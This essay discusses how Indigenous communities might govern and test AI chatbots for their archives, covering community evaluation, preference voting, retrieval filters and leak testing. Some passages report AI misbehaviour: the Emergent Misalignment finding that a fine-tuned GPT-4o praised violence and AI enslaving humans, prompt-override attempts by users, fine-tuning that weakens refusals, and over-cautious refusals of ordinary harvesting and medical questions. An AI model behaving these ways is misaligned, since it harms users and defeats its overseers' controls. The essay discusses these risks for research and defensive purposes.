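An uncle is answerable for the genealogy he gives his niece. If it is wrong and she repeats it at a funeral, she can go back to him, and he loses standing if he was careless. A chatbot may apologise and then give the next person the same genealogy. To be answerable, the archive needs a named person who receives complaints, can correct the passage and can tell earlier users about the error. Errors often harm people who did not make them. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*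 (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-screening tool, trained only on data from Chinese clinics, that gave Aboriginal patients in Australia a high rate of false positives.

### What Inuit and Aboriginal participants asked for

Inuit in Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, set out their priorities while working with university researchers on wildlife genetics. They wanted to preserve Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect, control its terms and get credit for them, for example by having the Elder who coined a new word named. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Inuit also claimed a right to control how others portray them when writing about their knowledge. Developers can meet the request for credit with a retrieval store but not with an adapter.

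The researchers and their Inuit partners drew up a list of nine domains of knowledge, starting from a workshop on muskoxen in January 2024. Inuit defined the terms in their own way, without having to fit them into an existing scientific list. Software then searched 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, for passages that matched the domains. Three academics who work closely with Indigenous communities each checked 35 of one method's matches. They judged 78% useful to communities but only 65% correctly categorised, and with 105 passages the second figure could easily be nine points too high or too low. Inuit helped decide what the software looks for, but the project has not yet reached the stage where community members check the results themselves.

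The Australian study *Relational Futures* (Carlson and Worrell, Macquarie University, 2026) asked more directly about AI. It surveyed 36 people online and held yarning circles, which are group conversations in an Indigenous tradition, with 22. That is too few to represent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people as a whole. Bledsoe (2026) reports in *Been briefed*, a summary of the report, that participants used AI a good deal but had mixed confidence in it, and did not reject it outright. One feared that Indigenous people would be left behind. Another thought that "cultural authority must always sit with mob, not technology", where "mob" means one's own people. *Relational Futures* recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people, community control of data, and clear limits on AI in care. Most of this concerns authority, which a more accurate chatbot would not provide.

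### Who should mark the answers?

Developers often use one language model to grade another because it costs little. When Microsoft's researchers tested their Māori models, they had GPT-5-chat choose the better of two answers to each of 1,000 questions (Zamir et al.). They randomised the order of the answers, which removes one source of bias, but the grader still has to be able to distinguish good Māori from bad.

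An experiment with Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, gives a reason to doubt that model judges can stand in for native speakers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares the scores that model judges and three native speakers gave to generated texts. On quality of language, the model judges scored a version of the old GPT-2 slightly above a much larger Russian model, by 2.66 to 2.56 out of 5. The native speakers scored the larger model higher, by about a point and a half. They read only 100 texts across all the models, so their exact scores are uncertain, but a community that relied on model judges could choose the wrong model if the judges reversed the ranking.

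Fluent language can also hide missing knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built a test of Igbo culture from Indigenous sources and had native speakers check it. Most of the models they tested lacked cultural knowledge even in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse, so a better translator would not have fixed the answers. Scores have probably risen since then, because the test included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has replaced several times. The warning that models can pick the right multiple-choice option by matching patterns should stay relevant for longer.

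A test also reflects its writers' idea of a fact. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines SimpleQA, a common test of short factual questions, and finds that its standard is English-language written records. SimpleQA has a cluster of questions on Colombian municipalities, apparently because individual question writers were interested in them. A test like this excludes an elder's account of where a river used to run unless somebody has published it.

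In Hawaiʻi, 22 public school educators took part in four workshops to design tools for checking AI output. They asked for tools that would identify sources, flag problematic answers and show whether an answer reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, which matters in Hawaiian practice. A genealogy would identify the document, as a normal citation does, and also show who taught the person who wrote it. Zhao and colleagues ran the workshops to produce designs, so the results do not show whether such a tool would catch more errors.

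In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) let community members and civil-society groups influence what to test in health chatbots in India, how to build the test and how to score it. Software then runs the evaluation. With this approach, an archive could repeat a test after every training run without bringing everyone back, though software that scores answers in a small language may make the same kind of mistakes as the Bashkir judges.

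Te Hiku's private test of its speech recogniser is still the clearest case of an Indigenous organisation setting its own standard and judging a model by it. No Indigenous community appears to have published a similar evaluation of a chatbot in 2026.

The invented archive could run such a test without much work. Each of the ten families would write ten questions, and ten fluent speakers would each mark all 100 answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. At three minutes an answer, the marking would take 50 hours in total. The speakers should mark accuracy, restrictions and purpose separately, because beautiful language could offset a revealed secret in an average. The archive can test answerability by reporting a deliberate error and timing how long the correction takes. It should also keep the questions private so that no developer trains on them.

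### When members disagree

Ten markers will not always agree. Some will prefer an older spelling, and two families may tell the story of the same flood with different endings. The usual way to turn such judgements into a model's behaviour is a kind of vote. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict their choices. In the standard version, it gives each answer a score r so that

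P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of members prefer answer A to answer B, A scores higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and in theory it multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.85/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If the odds begin even and β is 0.1, they end at about 4,800 to 1, so users will almost never see B even though 30% of members preferred it.

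Voting is easy to run, counts every member equally, and is not easily controlled by a small group. It suits questions such as how formal the chatbot should sound. It is a bad way to decide whether to reveal a men's ceremony, because most of the voters have no right to know what they are voting on. Averaging members' answers can also blend two families' versions of the flood story into a third that nobody tells.

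Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a more careful vote in 2023, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting software sorted people into opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 400 members and another has 100. If 95% of the first group and 10% of the second agree with a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. If 65% and 60% agree with another statement, it has only 64% support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.39.

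The researchers turned the highest-ranked statements into principles and trained a model on them. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The method protects a minority from having a rule forced on it, but it cannot help a minority that needs a rule the majority dislikes, because a rule that either group dislikes scores badly. It works best for people who have no existing structure of authority among them.

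Other projects examined who takes part and how. PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The models' rankings depended partly on whom the researchers sampled. STELA (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) had small groups from four communities in the United States discuss a model's answers instead of just scoring them, and compared the resulting norms with rules written by developers. Discussion brings out people's reasons, which a steward can write down and apply to new cases, but confident speakers can dominate the discussion.

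People can also vote only for the answers they are shown, so if those answers are all similar, a vote cannot record that someone wanted something else. In the archive, a family whose version of the flood was in neither answer would have to choose between two wrong ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. They therefore had a model write deliberately varied candidate answers, and released nearly 200,000 comparisons as the Community Alignment dataset.

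A community could instead defer to recognised authorities, such as elders for ceremony and a language authority for spelling. These people know the material, and their decisions have a standing that a poll lacks. But an outsider often decides who counts as recognised. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe how British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which gave their rule an appearance of participation. A company that consults one convenient elder can create a similar appearance. Even a legitimate authority may be wrong about what younger speakers say, or have a personal interest in how the model answers questions about the council.

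The remaining approach is to show several views. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) connected a large model to a set of smaller ones, each trained on text associated with a different group. The large model can summarise all their comments, follow the one that fits the user, or mix their probabilities:

P(answer) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(answer)

If the weights w match each group's size, an answer that 30% of people favour could appear about 30% of the time. Adding a group requires only one more small model. However, the groups did not govern these models, because the researchers assembled the text.

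Showing several views suits stories that families tell differently. Beginners want one spelling for a word, and several would exhaust them. Showing several views can also give a careless invention the same space as an account that forty people remember, or expose a family quarrel to strangers. It fails completely for restricted knowledge, because showing both sides means telling the secret.

No one of these methods works for everything, so the archive would do better to choose by the type of question.

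| Disagreement | Who settles it | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and tone | A vote of members, after advice from the language authority | Uses the preferred form and accepts the others |
| Versions of a story | Each family, for its own version | Names the family, and offers other versions if asked |
| Whether to restrict a passage | The people who hold the knowledge; one objection suspends access | Never receives the passage for users without permission |
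| Answers about the council | A reviewer whom the council did not appoint | Gives the documented accounts, including critical ones |

The rule that one objection suspends access gives a single person a lot of power. The rule needs a deadline for the other holders to respond, so that one person can't hide a passage for years over a personal grudge.

### Community rules, users' rights and the provider's policies

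A community can restrict its own knowledge, but that authority does not cover everything a user may ask, and it does not let the community restrict a member's access to ordinary help. If a child has eaten a plant whose uses are restricted, the chatbot should tell the parent to call the poison service, which it can do without revealing the plant's ceremonial use. It should also answer a woman who asks where to get help with a violent husband, even if the council would prefer that it didn't. An adult who asks what the archive holds about her own childhood has a claim to know, though perhaps not to hear what her aunt said in confidence.

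The company that provides a hosted base model also sets rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's own rules above instructions from whoever builds an application, and those above the user's, so the archive's system prompt would come second. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) lets operators restrict what Claude does, but by default Claude tells users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, and gives basic safety information when life is at risk. These rules would mostly protect the archive's users.

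Refusals to discuss a restricted subject can conflict with a custom that forbids even admitting that a ceremony exists. A partial solution is to give the same reply, "I can't help with that; please ask the archive", whether a subject is restricted or missing from the store. The user then learns that the chatbot cannot help, but not why.

A provider's caution may also get in the way of ordinary knowledge. The Inuit list of domains includes harvesting, traditional medicines and safe butchering practices. A model trained to be careful about animals and medical advice might refuse questions about these, or add so many warnings that the answer is hard to find. A community that runs an open-weight model on its own machine is free of the provider's changing policies, but the refusals trained into the weights remain. Further training can weaken these refusals, including the ones the community would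 want to keep.

### What a prompt, a filter and training can each do

Principles in a system prompt are the easiest to inspect and change. The archive can write, "When families tell a story differently, name the family whose version you are giving," and correct the wording the same afternoon. A capable model will follow this instruction most of the time. But the prompt is only part of the model's input, and a persistent user can add text that encourages the model to ignore it.

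Before the search begins, a filter outside the model removes the passages that the logged-in user may not see. It can also check the date for stories that belong to one season. Typing "I am an initiated man" does not change a user's permissions.

A filter that withholds restricted passages from the model enforces a restriction more reliably than training does. Training a model to refuse only makes a disclosure less likely. The knowledge may still be in its weights, and the model must infer from the user's words who is asking and whether an unusual question leads to the forbidden subject. With a filter, the model has no passage to reveal, however clever the question. An engineer can also check the filter completely, whereas nobody can test every question a person might ask a model. With 10,000 passages and six classes of user, there are 60,000 combinations, which a computer can test in seconds.

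The filter has its own weaknesses. It depends on correct labels, and an interview labelled unrestricted may mention a restricted place in passing. Cousins share passwords, and a saved conversation can show a restricted passage to the next person who uses the same tablet. The filter also does nothing about a story that was already in the training data.

A test on the culture of the Hakka, a Han Chinese minority in Taiwan, suggests that retrieval also improves accuracy. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) used software to draft 36,522 questions from reference works, and experts in Hakka language and culture cut these to 10,158. Three models answered the questions without retrieval and then with one search per question, which supplied up to three passages of about 150 tokens each.

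On recall questions, the search raised Gemini 2.5's score from 76.55% to 96.69%, cutting its errors to about a seventh. Llama 4 rose from 69.34% to 92.14%. On questions about creating something new from Hakka culture, the gains were only one to three points. Those questions were also multiple-choice, so they tested whether a model could recognise a good idea rather than produce one. The recall scores probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, since the store seems to have held much of the material the questions came from. Still, an archive's users often want an answer that somebody has already recorded.

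Community members may notice the difference too. In Bangladesh, *Mod-Guide* (2026) tested feedback on speech that offends religious and Indigenous minorities. In one Hindu expert's opinion, GPT-4's own responses were shallow compared with those it gave after retrieving material from the community.

Training on members' judgements is best for what people recognise but cannot easily write down, such as when a joke is too familiar or which word sounds like a translation from English. It can also unintentionally change other behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the new model sometimes praised violence or argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions,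 whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as the code.

An archive's data would be far more benign, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also have side effects. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more willing to answer harmful requests.

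If members train the archive's model on hundreds of examples to refuse women's questions about a men's ceremony, it might also become less helpful to women on other subjects, such as medicine or law. A filter avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the archive does train on such judgements, it should compare the old and new models on unrelated questions from different kinds of user.

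### What 200 clean tests prove

Before release, the archive will want to know whether the chatbot reveals restricted knowledge. Suppose testers make 200 independent attempts to get a restricted story out of it, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of causing a disclosure, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

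(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same number. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 similar questions would produce about 150 disclosures. A chatbot that receives 100 such questions a day would reach 10,000 in just over three months.

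The testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a leak to lower the bound to one in 10,000. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work for the few people who are allowed to know whether an answer reveals the story.

The result can look better than it is if the attempts are not independent or do not resemble what users will do. If the 200 attempts are 20 questions asked ten times each, the archive may learn little more from them than from 20 attempts, for which the bound is 14%. And if the attempts are schoolchildren's ordinary questions, the archive learns little about whether a collector could succeed by spending a weekend looking for the one wording that works.

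The same arithmetic applies to labels. If elders check a random 200 of the archive's 8,800 passages labelled unrestricted and find no mistake, up to about 130 could still contain something restricted. Unlike users' questions, the passages are a fixed list, so the elders could in principle read them all, starting with those that mention a ceremony or a sacred place.

### The case for leaving knowledge out

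Some knowledge may be unsuitable for a model even if the filter is perfect and every answer is right. In *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (2026), Carlson and Worrell report that they showed participants in Relational Futures an imaginary "AI Elder" that could help people reconnect with culture. The participants wanted to know whom it would speak for and answer to, and how it could have a real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell conclude that people trust Elders because of their relationships and responsibilities over time, and that software cannot take on such obligations.

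Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, says in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) that learning is open to everyone, but that the meaning of knowledge changes if nobody in the community vouches for it as right and true. He adds that respect comes from ceremony, such as the formal welcome called a pōwhiri, and that AI does not understand this. Hill reports that Amber Craig, the Māori technologist, sees information as a living treasure with a life force and a genealogy. If so, a story that an aunt tells her niece at the river, once the niece is ready, is different from the same words on a phone, because the waiting and the walk to the river are part of what the niece learns.

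Vaughan and Woolagoodja give the best reply. Wororra is an oral language. Over more than 40 years, the lawman Sam Woolagoodja shared knowledge with outside researchers, and much of the record is now held by institutions thousands of kilometres from his descendants. Working with those descendants, Vaughan and Woolagoodja used Claude to decipher field notebooks and compare genealogies, and did in hours what normally takes months. They then had Claude answer questions using only sources they trusted. They argue that asking and answering questions is closer than reading in a library to how Wororra people always used this knowledge. They propose a closed system, governed by the community, that might help young people who live in town, away from their country. The system is still a concept, so nobody knows yet whether young people would use it or Elders would approve of its answers.

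The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Field notes have already separated the words from the person and the place, so returning them to the community through a closed system takes nothing further away. More could be lost with a story that people still pass on in person, because a convenient chatbot could give the niece a reason not to go to the river. The story's holders should be able to keep it out of the system without proving that harm would follow, because they know what the telling involves and an outsider cannot test their claim without first being told the story.

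If a community leaves the aunt's story out of the model, a grandchild in a distant city may never make the journey to hear it, and if the aunt dies first, the story may be lost. The community may accept that loss, or record her now and decide about a model later. In the meantime, when someone asks about the river, the chatbot can still give the everyday facts and, if the aunt has agreed, suggest going to see her.
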